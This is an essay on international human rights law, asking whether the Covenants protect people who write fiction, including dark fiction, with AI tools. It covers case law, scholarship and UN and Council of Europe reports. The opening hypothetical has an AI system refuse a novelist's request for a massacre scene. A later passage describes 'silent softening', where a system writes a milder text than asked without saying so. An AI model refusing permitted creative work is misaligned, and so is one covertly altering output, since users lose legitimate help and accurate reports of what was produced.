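# Do users' artistic freedom rights extend to creating with AI tools?

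## What do the two human rights Covenants protect when they protect art?

A novelist is writing about a civil war. She wants one chapter told from the point of view of a militia commander on the day his men kill everyone in a village, and she wants him calm and rather pleased with himself. She describes the scene to an AI system and asks for a draft, but the system declines to write it.

Artistic freedom is the freedom to make, share and enjoy art without undue interference. In international law it rests mainly on two treaties, known as the Covenants: the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR) and the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (ICESCR). The UN General Assembly adopted both on 16 December 1966, and they took effect in 1976. No UN treaty body is known to have ruled on whether they cover a person who writes fiction using an AI system.

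The novelist is a user, a person who writes with an AI system, whether for a living or for pleasure. The provider is the company that offers the system and sets its rules. The novelist met a refusal, which means the system declined to write the text she requested, either because of how the model behaves or because a separate filter stepped in. Her chapter is dark fiction, which depicts cruelty, crime, abuse, hatred, self-harm or despair, often from the point of view of a character involved. Whether the Covenants give her a claim, and against whom, depends first on what they protect and whom they bind.

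### The treaty texts

Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the right to hold opinions and, in its second paragraph, the right to freedom of expression. Everyone may seek, receive and share information and ideas of every kind, in speech, in writing, "in the form of art, or through any other media of his choice". Because the list names art, a painter or novelist need not show that a work is journalism or political speech for it to be protected. The closing words extend the right to media not on the list and let people choose which medium to use.

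The standard commentary on Article 19 of the ICCPR is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who oversee the treaty. The comment lists artistic expression alongside journalism, teaching and religious discourse, and extends protection to work that many people would find deeply offensive. A chapter is therefore not excluded from Article 19 just because its narrator is a contented mass murderer, though states may restrict such work under certain conditions.

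The ICESCR treats art as a part of culture. Article 15(1)(a) recognizes the right "to take part in cultural life". *General comment No. 21* (2009), from the ICESCR's expert body, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR), is devoted to that right. Article 15(1)(b) recognizes the right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", which may bear on tools like language models. Article 15(1)(c) protects the "moral and material interests", roughly credit and income, that an author has in "any scientific, literary or artistic production of which he is the author". In Article 15(3), states undertake "to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity".

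Farida Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on cultural rights, counted Article 15(3) and Article 19(2) among the most explicit guarantees of artistic freedom in international law. Other treaties often protect it only by implication. The European Convention on Human Rights, as Shaheed (2013) pointed out in *The right to freedom of artistic expression and creativity*, guarantees expression in general without specifically mentioning art.

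### When a state may limit these rights

Neither right is absolute. Article 19(3) of the ICCPR sets the conditions for restricting expression, which lawyers usually present as a three-part test. A restriction must be provided by law, serve one of a fixed list of aims, and be necessary and proportionate.

A vote in parliament is not enough to satisfy the first part. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a rule counts as law only if the public can find it, it is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it does not leave officials free to forbid whatever they like. The only permitted aims are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. A government cannot rely on any other reason, even one that would justify limiting a different right. For necessity, the Committee expects the state to choose the least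 intrusive measure that would achieve its aim and to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The state bears the burden of proof throughout.

The ICESCR has a looser clause. Its Article 4 lets a state limit the rights by law if the limits are "compatible with the nature of these rights" and imposed "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". The article does not list specific aims, so a determined government can justify many restrictions as promoting general welfare. Shaheed drew on General comment No. 21 to bring the ICESCR closer to the ICCPR, holding that limits on cultural rights must also be necessary and proportionate, and must rest on transparent rules that the state applies consistently.

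The difference matters less for a state that has joined both treaties. Article 5(2) of the ICESCR bars a state from restricting a right that exists under another convention on the pretext that the ICESCR recognises it to a lesser extent. So if such a state bans a novel, it cannot avoid the three-part test by citing general welfare. The position is different for a state that has joined only the ICESCR, such as China.

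### Everyone, and not only artists

Both treaties give these rights to "everyone". Shaheed declined to define art and denied that artists should have additional rights. She held that all persons have the freedom to express themselves and create, and that expression is protected whether or not it is artistic.

Nobody therefore has to decide whether the novelist is a serious writer or whether her chapter is any good, questions the law probably could not settle. A retired bus driver who writes horror stories for three friends has the same right under Article 19 as a Nobel laureate. Even if a critic showed that the stories were not art, they would still be expression.

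Some governments have endorsed this reading. In September 2015 Latvia read out a statement at the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 53 states, a little over a quarter of the UN's members. It affirmed that freedom of expression belongs to all without discrimination and includes creative and artistic work. *UN HRC*, an account by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, reproduces the text and reports that three months earlier the sponsors of a draft resolution on the same subject had withdrawn it for lack of consensus. The United States was among the leaders of both efforts. The legal basis for this reading is the word "everyone" in the Covenants. The joint statement commits only the states that joined it, so it is better evidence of political support than of law.

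### Who interprets the Covenants

The Human Rights Committee is a panel of independent experts that monitors the ICCPR, and CESCR does the same for the ICESCR. The Human Rights Council, which is easy to confuse with the Committee, is a political body made up of governments. It appoints special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, such as Shaheed, that report on a subject.

Each committee reviews the reports that states must submit on how they are carrying out the treaty, and publishes general comments explaining how it interprets particular articles. The Human Rights Committee can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have joined an additional treaty, the Optional Protocol.

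A general comment is authoritative but not binding in itself. The treaty binds the state, and no committee can add an article to it. But the committees are responsible for interpreting these treaties, they draw on decades of cases and reports, and others rely on their interpretations. Shaheed, for example, cited General comment No. 34 as the document that had clarified the meaning of Article 19. A government can reject a general comment, but it should then offer a better reading of the treaty. A special rapporteur's report carries less weight because it is the work of one expert, and it is only as persuasive as its reasoning.

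None of these bodies can force a state to comply. When the Human Rights Committee considered Russia's record under the ICCPR in 2022, Russia did not attend. Britain's human rights ambassador recalled that the committee "spoke to an empty room" (Sanders (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council 61*).

### The case of Hak-Chul Shin

UN bodies have decided few cases about art. The one that bears most directly on Article 19 concerns a painting.

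Between July 1986 and August 1987 Hak-Chul Shin, a professional artist in South Korea, painted *Rice Planting*. In the lower half a farmer ploughs a field with a bull and sweeps symbols of foreign power and military rule into the sea, including tanks, Coca-Cola, Rambo, E.T., Ronald Reagan and South Korea's own president. In the upper half villagers feast and dance near a North Korean mountain. Shin called the painting a dream of peaceful unification that came out of his rural childhood. The police arrested him in August 1989, and prosecutors charged him under the National Security Law with an "enemy-benefiting expression", an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison.

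The case spent ten years in the courts. A judge acquitted Shin in 1992, and three more judges upheld the acquittal in 1994. According to Shin, a copy of the painting hung in the National Gallery of Modern Art that same year. In 1998 the Supreme Court reversed the acquittal. It preferred the view of a prosecution expert who thought the picture showed a class struggle to overthrow the South Korean state. Shin says this expert was a former North Korean spy and former painting teacher who worked for a police research institute. At the retrial in August 1999, the court convicted Shin, put him on probation and ordered the canvas confiscated.

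Shin took his complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee in 2000. According to the Committee's *Hak-Chul Shin v. Republic of Korea* (2004), South Korea argued that expression is fully protected as long as it does not infringe the law, and that Article 19 itself allows restrictions. It also argued that the confiscation was lawful, so Shin had no ground for a retrial or compensation.

This argument is circular. If breaking a law were enough to lose the protection of Article 19, the right would cover only what parliament had not forbidden. The committee found that the painting "plainly falls within the scope" of Article 19(2) and recalled that the provision expressly mentions art. Even if the authorities had acted within Korean law, that met only the first part of the test. They also had to name one of the listed aims and show why it was necessary to convict Shin and seize the painting. The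 government named no aim in its submissions. The committee noted that the Korean courts had relied on national security, but the government had to demonstrate "the precise nature of the threat" and had not tried to. The committee found a violation and held that South Korea had to compensate Shin, pay his legal costs, annul his conviction and return the painting in its original condition.

The committee never said whether *Rice Planting* meant the childhood dream or the call to revolution. It did not have to, because a hostile interpretation of a work is not yet evidence that the work threatens anyone. This reasoning helps any writer whose narrator holds monstrous views. But South Korea argued so little that the case cannot show how the committee would weigh a properly prepared security argument. Shin also faced police, prosecutors and a court order over a finished work, whereas the novelist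 faces a company's software over an unwritten chapter.

### What states owe, and which states

Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties into respecting, protecting and fulfilling rights, and a group of states used the same terms in Norway's *60th anniversary of the Covenants* (2026). A state respects a right by leaving people alone when they use it, a duty South Korea broke when it convicted Shin. It protects a right by stopping others from destroying it, for instance by investigating and prosecuting people who threaten a cartoonist. It fulfils a right by taking active steps to make it usable. Article 15(2) of the ICESCR calls for such steps towards "the conservation, the development and the diffusion of science and culture", which could mean libraries, art schools or grants.

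Most countries have accepted these duties. On 30 April 2026, the ICCPR had 175 parties and the ICESCR 173, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). But the United States and China, where most of the large AI providers are based, have each joined only one Covenant. The United States is a party to the ICCPR, and China to the ICESCR.

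The United States is a party to the ICCPR but not to the ICESCR. *US Ratification of International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* records that it deposited its ratification of the ICCPR on 8 June 1992, with effect from 8 September. Article 20 of that treaty requires states to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to hatred, and the United States attached a reservation that the article does not require or authorise any US measure that would restrict free speech. It also declared that it would follow its own Constitution whenever it restricted expression. It signed the ICESCR in 1977 but never ratified it, and UNHCR's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a table of that treaty's parties, lists it as a non-party.

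China, by contrast, ratified the ICESCR in 2001 but has not ratified the ICCPR, which it signed on 5 October 1998 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*). Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China* explains that, having signed, China must act in good faith and not defeat the treaty's purpose, though the specific provisions do not yet bind it.

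Of the two Covenants, the United States is therefore bound only by the one that protects art "of his choice" and has a closed list of aims, and China only by the one that protects creative activity and has a general-welfare clause. Neither government has accepted the complaints procedure that Shin used. States can also avoid other kinds of supervision. In November 2026 the United States stayed away from the Human Rights Council's review of its record for the second year running (Foulkes, 2026, *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running*). That review is separate from the Human Rights Committee's work, and missing it does not change a state's obligations under the ICCPR.

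### Why the provider is not bound

A user in France or Brazil, which have joined both Covenants, holds both sets of rights wherever the provider has its headquarters, but she holds them against a state. Article 2(2) of the ICCPR places its duties on "each State Party". Article 2 of the ICESCR opens with the same words, and Article 26 of that treaty allows only states, not companies, to join.

The ICESCR's preamble and Article 5(1) refer to individuals and groups as well as states, but neither makes a software company a party to the treaty. The preamble mentions a responsibility of individuals to strive for the observance of the rights, but a preamble creates no enforceable duty. Article 5(1) denies that "any State, group or person" may use the treaty to destroy the rights of others, which only blocks a misuse of the text.

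The Covenants cover private conduct indirectly, through the state's duty to protect. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states must protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, but only to the extent that the right can sensibly apply between private parties, which is a large and vague qualification. If a government had ordered the provider to block scenes of massacre, the order would be a state restriction and would have to pass the three-part test, like the seizure of Shin's canvas. If the provider made the rule by itself, it has broken neither Covenant, and the novelist can argue under them only that her government should have acted. A separate, non-binding standard, the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, covers what the provider itself ought to do.

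## Is a story written with an AI system the user's own expression?

The novelist has a claim only if someone has interfered with a right of hers. Suppose her government made it a crime to generate massacre scenes with AI. The government would have to justify the ban under the three-part test if the chapter is her expression. But if the chapter is only a machine's output, the government could argue that it has silenced nobody and that Article 19 of the ICCPR does not apply.

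### The medium of her choice

Her simplest argument relies on the closing words of Article 19(2), which let people use any media they choose. The phrase is open-ended, and the UN Human Rights Committee already takes it to include the internet, which did not exist when the article was adopted in 1966. A language model would be another medium, and this novelist gives it instructions much as others type or dictate to a secretary.

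The word "media" is ambiguous. It can mean the materials used to make a work, such as a painter's oil or charcoal, or the channel that carries a finished work to an audience, such as a broadcaster's. In paragraph 12 of General comment No. 34, the committee leans towards the second meaning. It holds that Article 19 protects "all forms of expression and the means of their dissemination". The forms it lists include spoken, written and sign language, images and objects of art, and the means include books, newspapers, pamphlets, posters, banners, dress and legal submissions, along with audio-visual, electronic and internet-based modes of expression. Nearly all of these means carry a finished message to other people, and the committee did not mention pens, cameras or typewriters. Paragraph 12 covers both the form of the novelist's chapter, which is writing, and the book that will carry it to readers,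 but it does not mention the tool she used to make it.

Paragraph 15 helps her only a little. The committee asks states to take account of new communication technology and to ensure that individuals have access to it. But it was thinking of the internet and mobile phones as a network for exchanging ideas, which is again about reaching other people.

Still, the omission is weak evidence that the committee meant to exclude tools. It offered its lists as examples, took several of them from complaints it had already decided, and had no reason in 2011 to think about software that drafts prose. Also, if the right to written expression did not cover the means of writing, a government could easily get around it by banning word processors instead of novels.

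The treaty's other languages support the wider reading. Article 53 of the ICCPR makes the Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish texts equally authentic. Where the English has "media", the French has *moyen*, a means, and the Spanish has *procedimiento*, a procedure or process. Writing by instructing a machine is plainly a process. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must presume that all the authentic versions mean the same thing and, if a difference remains, choose the meaning that best reconciles them. Reading "media" as any means of expression reconciles the versions better than reading it as channels.

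The argument from choice of medium probably does protect a novelist's decision to work with an AI system from a state that would forbid it. But it does not settle whose expression the resulting text is, just as a politician's freedom to use a speechwriter does not change who wrote the speech.

### Seeking, receiving and imparting

Article 19(2) protects seeking, receiving and imparting information and ideas. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, uses this to avoid most of the argument about authorship. She argues that individuals have a right to seek and receive information of any kind, including generative AI output. If they share that output as part of their own speech, their right to impart information also protects them. A government that restricts AI output must therefore meet the usual conditions for limiting expression.

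On this view, the novelist has a right from the moment she types her request, and nobody has to work out which sentences are hers. Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, had reached much the same position three years earlier. In The Future of Free Speech's *Symposium on AI, Free Speech, and Human Rights* (2023), a summary of a meeting in Nashville, he says the application of Article 19 to generative AI is unexplored. He thinks Article 19 most likely protects AI-generated content because it covers information and ideas however they were produced. Barata compares limits on AI content with internet shutdowns, which is a good comparison because a shutdown harms people who wanted to read the content, whoever or whatever wrote it.

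The official experts on free expression have taken a compatible position. In October 2025 the UN special rapporteur on the subject and three regional counterparts adopted OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They affirmed that an AI system cannot itself claim human rights, and that when states respond to the risks of AI, any restriction on seeking, receiving or imparting information must pass the three-part test. The declaration is not binding, but it shows that the experts most concerned with Article 19 see no exception for AI.

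The novelist may feel that a right to receive gives her less than she wanted, because a bookshop customer has that right too and she thinks of herself as writing. Aswad's condition for the right to impart is that people share the output "as part of their own speech". A chapter that the novelist mostly did not type may or may not meet that condition, and American lawyers have been arguing about a similar question.

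### The case that the words are not hers

The American debate is about the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has given the fullest argument against users' claim to this protection. He starts with the worry that courts may strike down laws meant to stop AI systems from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Such laws will have to limit what the systems output, and if those outputs are protected speech, courts will apply their strictest tests.

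Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), replies that when an AI system produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He argues that people prompt a system to get something new, such as an answer, a poem or a joke, not to have it repeat their own thoughts, so the answer is "no more the asker's speech than a human's answer would be". He contrasts this with typing a political message into Twitter, which merely distributes what the user wrote. He adds that developers do not write by hand the rules that produce a model's output, and that those rules are too complex for anyone to interpret. Outside trivial examples, he argues, it is nearly impossible to make or use a model so that it reliably expresses one's own thoughts.

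That leaves the company and the model as possible speakers. Salib rejects both because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and the model has no speech rights.

Salib still thinks the First Amendment limits what the government may do. In his account, it has a core of protected speech and an outer zone of things that are useful for producing speech. He places listening, loudspeakers, theatres and radio waves in the outer zone, along with AI output, which belongs there either as something people have an interest in hearing or as a tool. His examples of AI as a tool are editors, proofreaders, brainstormers and "sometimes even mediums for performing speech". Courts apply more lenient tests to laws that burden this outer zone, so legislators would have considerable room to regulate AI output.

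Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that generative models lack intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users can have no speech right to receive them.

The scholars on the other side rely on different people's rights. By Salib's account, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggest in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that outputs will in many common cases be the speech of the system's creators. At the Nashville meeting, Volokh made the case for users, saying that the First Amendment protects their right to obtain, gather and distribute what an AI system generates, much as it protects a person who films something and shares the footage. Another position bears directly on the novelist's case. In her introduction in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* post, Aswad notes that some scholars base protection, at the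 very least, on users' rights to receive information and "to create their own speech".

Cass Sunstein's argument for a right to create applies even when AI generates the text. If a government forbids people to produce material with AI, he wrote in a 2023 paper that Salib quotes, "the person who is being regulated is a person". Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues from consequences that a country is better off treating AI output as speech than letting its government decide what AI systems may output. Neither argument requires showing who composed a given sentence.

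Salib's comparison with a human's answer works well for someone who asks a question, but badly for a writer who invents the commander and the village, rejects a draft because the man is too obviously a monster, and dictates the last line. The writer can also make the system start again fifteen times, which people in conversation cannot normally do to each other. The technical point is less damaging than it looks, because it concerns what a user can predict before the text appears, and a writer can read the text afterwards and throw it away. Similarly, a street photographer does not know exactly how the crowd will be standing when the shutter opens, but we usually accept that the photograph is hers.

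The two sides disagree mainly about the stage when the text is on the novelist's screen and she has not yet adopted it. They are closer once she sends the finished chapter to a publisher under her own name, because a human is then certainly communicating, and Salib's category of tools for speech can include that.

### What carries over to Article 19

The US Constitution protects "speech", so American lawyers need to know whether AI output is speech. Article 19(2) protects "information and ideas of all kinds", which is wider. A farmer who asks for a river gauge's readings is seeking information, even though they were recorded automatically, without any intent to communicate. The UN Human Rights Committee also holds that people have a right of access to information held by public bodies, whatever its source. That rule concerns government records, so it does not settle the case of a chatbot,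 but it fits badly with the idea that information needs an author who intends something. Atkinson and colleagues' argument from missing intention is therefore much weaker under Article 19(2), at least against the right to receive information.

Salib's ranking of listening below speaking does not apply under Article 19 either. Article 19(2) protects both receiving and imparting information and ideas, and the conditions in Article 19(3) apply to both. A state that stopped the novelist from obtaining the scene would have to satisfy the same three-part test as a state that stopped her from publishing it. The test leaves room for judgement about proportionality, and a committee might give less weight to a throwaway story than to a novel that someone worked on for years. The degree of her involvement could therefore affect how easily a state meets the test, but the state would still have to meet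 it.

Article 19 also has a wider geographic reach than the First Amendment. Its rights belong to everyone, "regardless of frontiers", while the First Amendment, as Salib points out, protects people within the United States' legal and territorial jurisdiction. Salib treats AI systems rather like foreign speakers, who have no First Amendment rights themselves but whom Americans may have an interest in hearing.

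Salib's description of what people do with these systems still applies under the Covenant. A user who types one line and receives two thousand words did not compose those words, whichever law applies. Sunstein's point also holds, since the Covenant too covers what a state does to a person.

Authorship also matters less under Article 19 than the American argument suggests, because the article protects people who impart information and ideas, whether or not the ideas are their own. Translators, booksellers and newspaper editors all impart what other people wrote. If the novelist publishes a chapter that a machine largely composed, she is still imparting it.

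### The first American ruling

The first US court to face the question did so in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who took his own life in February 2024. According to the complaint, he did so moments after telling a Character.AI chatbot that he would "come home right now". The chatbot was imitating Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) recounts.

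Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot, asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. It compared the suit to earlier ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its lawyer wrote in a motion quoted by Courthouse News, "The medium makes no difference," which is close to the novelist's argument from Article 19. Garcia answered that AI output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. She relied on an older case about a talking cat named Blackie, in which the judges wrote that Blackie "can clearly speak for himself" and saw no need for the people bringing the appeal to assert his free-speech rights (National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*).

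In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but that she let the company assert the First Amendment rights of its users, who in her view have a right to receive what the chatbots produce.

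News outlets disagreed about what the judge had decided. Courthouse News reported that, according to her, large language models are not speech, whereas Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* described a "punt" in which she declined to rule. The second account fits her words better, because she had to decide only whether the suit could continue and left the speech question open for later. Supporters of free-speech protection still disliked the result. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the American free-speech group FIRE, called her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) objected that she might have opened the way to a wrong and unfortunate answer.

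The trial judge never had to give a final answer. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several such suits (Nolan (2026), *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the matter, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case therefore leaves only the judge's provisional remark, which other courts are free to ignore.

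The argument has since moved to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In July 2026 a journalist asked a columnist whether a story drafted with AI would lose its constitutional protection. The columnist replied that courts had given no definitive guidance and that the answer mostly depended on whom one asked (Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*).

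In all these cases, a company is defending itself against people who say its product contributed to a death. None involves a writer defending her work. If a court had to consider a ban on AI-assisted war novels, it would be hearing from an author and might hardly need to ask whether a machine can speak.

### The Council of Europe's criteria

European officials have approached the matter from the writer's side. The Council of Europe is the organisation of 46 states behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 10 of that convention protects freedom of expression. In December 2025 its committee on media adopted the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The note is advice and does not bind courts. It acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI, and that people still debate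 whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as other human expression. AI-assisted expression here means a text that a person makes with an AI system and presents or keeps as her own. The committee suggested four considerations:

- whether the expression comes about under an individual's agency, or in a partly or fully automated way, or through an AI agent acting autonomously;
- the technical and design choices at each layer of the system, the reasons for them, and their effect on freedom of expression;
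- the substance of what the human expression conveys, given that the output draws both on the user's prompt and on other people's earlier expression;
- the relationship between the human input and the output, including how far the output reflects, transforms or departs from what the user originally intended.

According to an endnote in the version that the Council of Europe (2026) issued later, the committee assumed that freedom of expression should protect everything a human expresses, whether through a medium wholly under her control or indirectly through a generative AI product. It did not mean to give AI-generated content any quasi-human right. Its assumption is nearly the same as the medium-of-choice argument, although the treaty it relied on does not contain that phrase.

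Agency and the relation between input and output are sensible criteria. The criterion on design choices is harder to defend as a test of whether the novelist's own chapter deserves protection, because she did not make those choices and usually cannot see them. The criterion on intent could also backfire. Suppose she asks for a contented commander and gets a remorseful one through silent softening, where the system writes a milder text than the user asked for without saying so. On a mechanical reading, the chapter is then less her expression and gets less protection because somebody else's design moved it away from her intention. It would be better to set aside any changes the provider caused and then ask how far the text follows her intention. The committee did not say how much weight each consideration carries, so a court could adopt that reading.

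### Four ways to make the chapter

Suppose the novelist writes the whole chapter herself and asks the system to tighten the dialogue and cut three hundred words. She has the right to impart the result, just as she would if a human editor had made the changes. She clearly exercises agency, and the text follows her intention closely. Even Salib's view poses little threat to her claim, because he counts editing among the uses of AI as a tool for speech. She also has a right to receive the system's suggestions, but she hardly needs to rely on that right here.

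Now suppose she types none of the final sentences. Over sixty exchanges she decides that the commander will shave while the killing goes on, that he will worry about his boots, and that nobody in the chapter will weep. She has the system rewrite the ending nine times. Most of the wording is the system's, but the scene is hers in roughly the way a film belongs to a director who never touches the camera. The right to impart should cover this as well. The Council of Europe's criteria favour her on agency and intent, and there is little basis left for comparing the scene to somebody else's answer to a question. She also receives each draft, and her right to receive it protects the work before she has settled on anything.

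A user contributes less when she asks in one line for a scene about a militia commander after a massacre and gets back two thousand words. Her idea is in the scene, but it is a thin one, and most of what makes the scene good or bad came from elsewhere. While she is only reading it, only the right to receive clearly applies. If she then decides that the scene is what she wants and publishes it, she is imparting it, and Article 19 protects her even if she changed nothing. Aswad's condition is that she share it as part of her own speech, and publishing the scene as her own work would probably meet it. Publishing it may still be a poor basis for claiming authorship, which matters more for copyright and for the cultural rights in the ICESCR.

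Finally, suppose a small publisher uses an AI agent to sort its mail, and the agent, unprompted, writes a story about a massacre and files it in a folder. The agent has no human rights and no person had anything to express, so neither the right to impart information nor the right to receive it applies while the file stays unopened. The right to receive applies once an employee finds the story and reads it, and the right to impart applies if she sends it to a magazine. The publisher would be in a different position if it had set up the agent to write and publish stories every day, because a person would have decided to put fiction before the public, though without choosing any particular story.

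The hardest boundary to draw is between a one-line prompt and a long collaboration, because users move from one to the other all the time. A state gains little from this uncertainty, because the user has at least one right under Article 19(2) wherever the boundary falls, and the state must justify any interference under Article 19(3).

### A draft that nobody else reads

The novelist may never show the chapter to anyone. Perhaps she only wanted to find out how a man like the commander might think. Imparting normally requires a recipient, so she may not have expressed anything.

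In paragraph 11 of General comment No. 34, the UN Human Rights Committee describes the right as covering every form of idea and opinion "capable of transmission to others". A chapter on a hard disk is capable of transmission whether or not she ever sends it. The phrase should not be given too much weight, because the committee took it from complaints against Canada about English-language shop signs in Quebec, which are public. But excluding unsent writing would have an odd result. The police could destroy a manuscript the evening before its author posted it to a publisher, and Article 19 would not protect her right to impart it until the next day.

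The right to seek and receive information also supports her, because it does not depend on sharing that information. So does Article 17 of the ICCPR, which protects privacy and which the committee lists among the provisions that contain guarantees for opinion or expression.

A bolder argument would place private drafts under Article 19(1), the right to hold opinions, which a state may never restrict. People do work out what they think by writing, and the joint declaration says that AI intrudes on this absolute right where it undermines human autonomy or creativity. But that passage is about manipulation by AI, and the views of a contented murderer in a novel are not the novelist's opinions. It is safer to say that an unread draft has the ordinary protection of Article 19(2). That protection is still substantial, because a state would struggle to show a direct and immediate connection between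 a threat and a text that nobody has seen.

Drafts made with an AI system are rarely that private, though. Unless the model runs on her own computer, the chapter passes through the provider's servers, and a filter may check it before she reads it. A government that wanted to police unpublished fiction could order the provider to check drafts and wouldn't need to search her desk.

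## What does the right to take part in cultural life add?

Article 19 of the ICCPR mostly protects the novelist from interference, but Article 15 of the ICESCR may also entitle her to support. CESCR reads the right to take part in cultural life as requiring a state both not to interfere and to act, including by "ensuring preconditions for participation". If somebody cannot write without an AI system, the state might have to help that person get one.

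CESCR has not yet worked out what the article means for AI. Its session ending in February 2026 included only "an initial reflection on artificial intelligence" (UN Geneva, 2026). Two months later, a panel in New York discussed a draft UN study of AI and cultural rights, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI*. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* that human rights scholars have paid the subject little attention. The argument therefore has to start from general comments that CESCR wrote with libraries, laboratories and folk traditions in mind.

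### Acting creatively

In General comment No. 21, CESCR holds that everyone has the right "to act creatively and take part in creative activity", alone or with others. It includes written literature and "methods of production or technology" in culture. The novelist exercises this right while she works, even if nobody else reads the draft, because acting creatively, unlike imparting ideas, needs no recipient.

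CESCR adds that nobody may suffer discrimination for choosing "to practise or not to practise a particular cultural activity". If writing with AI is such an activity, the rule protects both people who do it and novelists who choose not to.

Article 15(3), which protects the freedom indispensable for research and creative activity, supports a novelist's choice of tools more directly. CESCR links it to the freedom to create, which obliges states to abolish censorship in the arts, but has said little else about creative activity. It went further on research in *General comment No. 25* (2020), holding that researchers must be free to define the aims of their research and "the methods to be adopted". Because the treaty protects research and creative activity in the same sentence, novelists should also be free to choose their methods.

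This is a better argument for AI tools than the ambiguous word "media" in Article 19, because it plainly concerns how people make a work. It is still an analogy, and a government could answer that science depends on method in a way that fiction does not. But a state that could forbid dictation, outlining or co-writing would control much of what novelists produced. The novelist also does not have to prove that she cannot write without AI, because "indispensable" describes the freedom, not the tool.

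### A report that both sides can cite

In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, a report to the UN General Assembly, Alexandra Xanthaki (2025), the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, gives a mostly hostile account of what AI does to creative work, based on 86 questionnaire responses. She grants that AI tools offer "amazing support" and can "amplify the exercise of the right to participate in cultural life", but argues that large, profit-driven technology companies have hijacked most of them.

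She says that companies train models on creative works without consent, and that the models reproduce the statistical average of those works, which pushes everyone towards the same styles. She also says that recommendation algorithms make unfashionable work hard to find, that people who rely on AI tools lose skills and confidence, and that artists lose income. She wants states to urgently set limits on these companies. Her proposals include transparency about training data, human rights impact assessments before a company releases a model, and independent oversight with a complaints procedure.

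Xanthaki calls AI a tool that people can use creatively but "not a source of creative soul". However good it is, she regards "purely synthetic" material as "an automatic addition" and not as creative work. She values a poem partly for the process behind it, including the writer's memories and decisions. Much of her account of what sets human creativity apart quotes a submission from Saudi Arabia.

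A government that wanted to restrict AI-assisted novels could say that the UN's own expert denies that machine-made text is creative, warns of "intellectual laziness", and wants creative life safeguarded "against encroachment by AI".

The novelist could quote the same report in reply. Xanthaki says Article 15(3) covers the right of everyone, not only recognised artists, to be creative in all fields of life. She criticises societies that draw an artificial line between people who create and "mere executors or consumers". Her worry about sameness also applies well to a system that makes every militia commander remorseful. Global Issues' *Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (2026) reports that she said in February 2026 that AI must not limit the rights of "anyone who wants to take part in artistic life".

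The novelist has the better reading. Xanthaki dismisses only "purely synthetic" material, which she wants people to distinguish from human-driven content, and a scene that a writer directs over sixty exchanges is human-driven. Text from a one-line prompt is closer to purely synthetic, and Xanthaki does not say where the line falls. Even purely synthetic text may be information that people have a right to receive under Article 19. The limits she proposes concern how companies gather data, pay artists and promote works. She does not ask states to limit the subjects that people may write about with AI.

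Xanthaki does not discuss a system that declines to write, either. Her closest point is a warning that recommendation algorithms can serve as "tools of censorship" against works on sensitive or polarising subjects. That warning concerns existing works that have lost their audience, so applying it to the novelist's unwritten chapter requires an argument that Xanthaki did not make.

### Is there a right to have an AI system?

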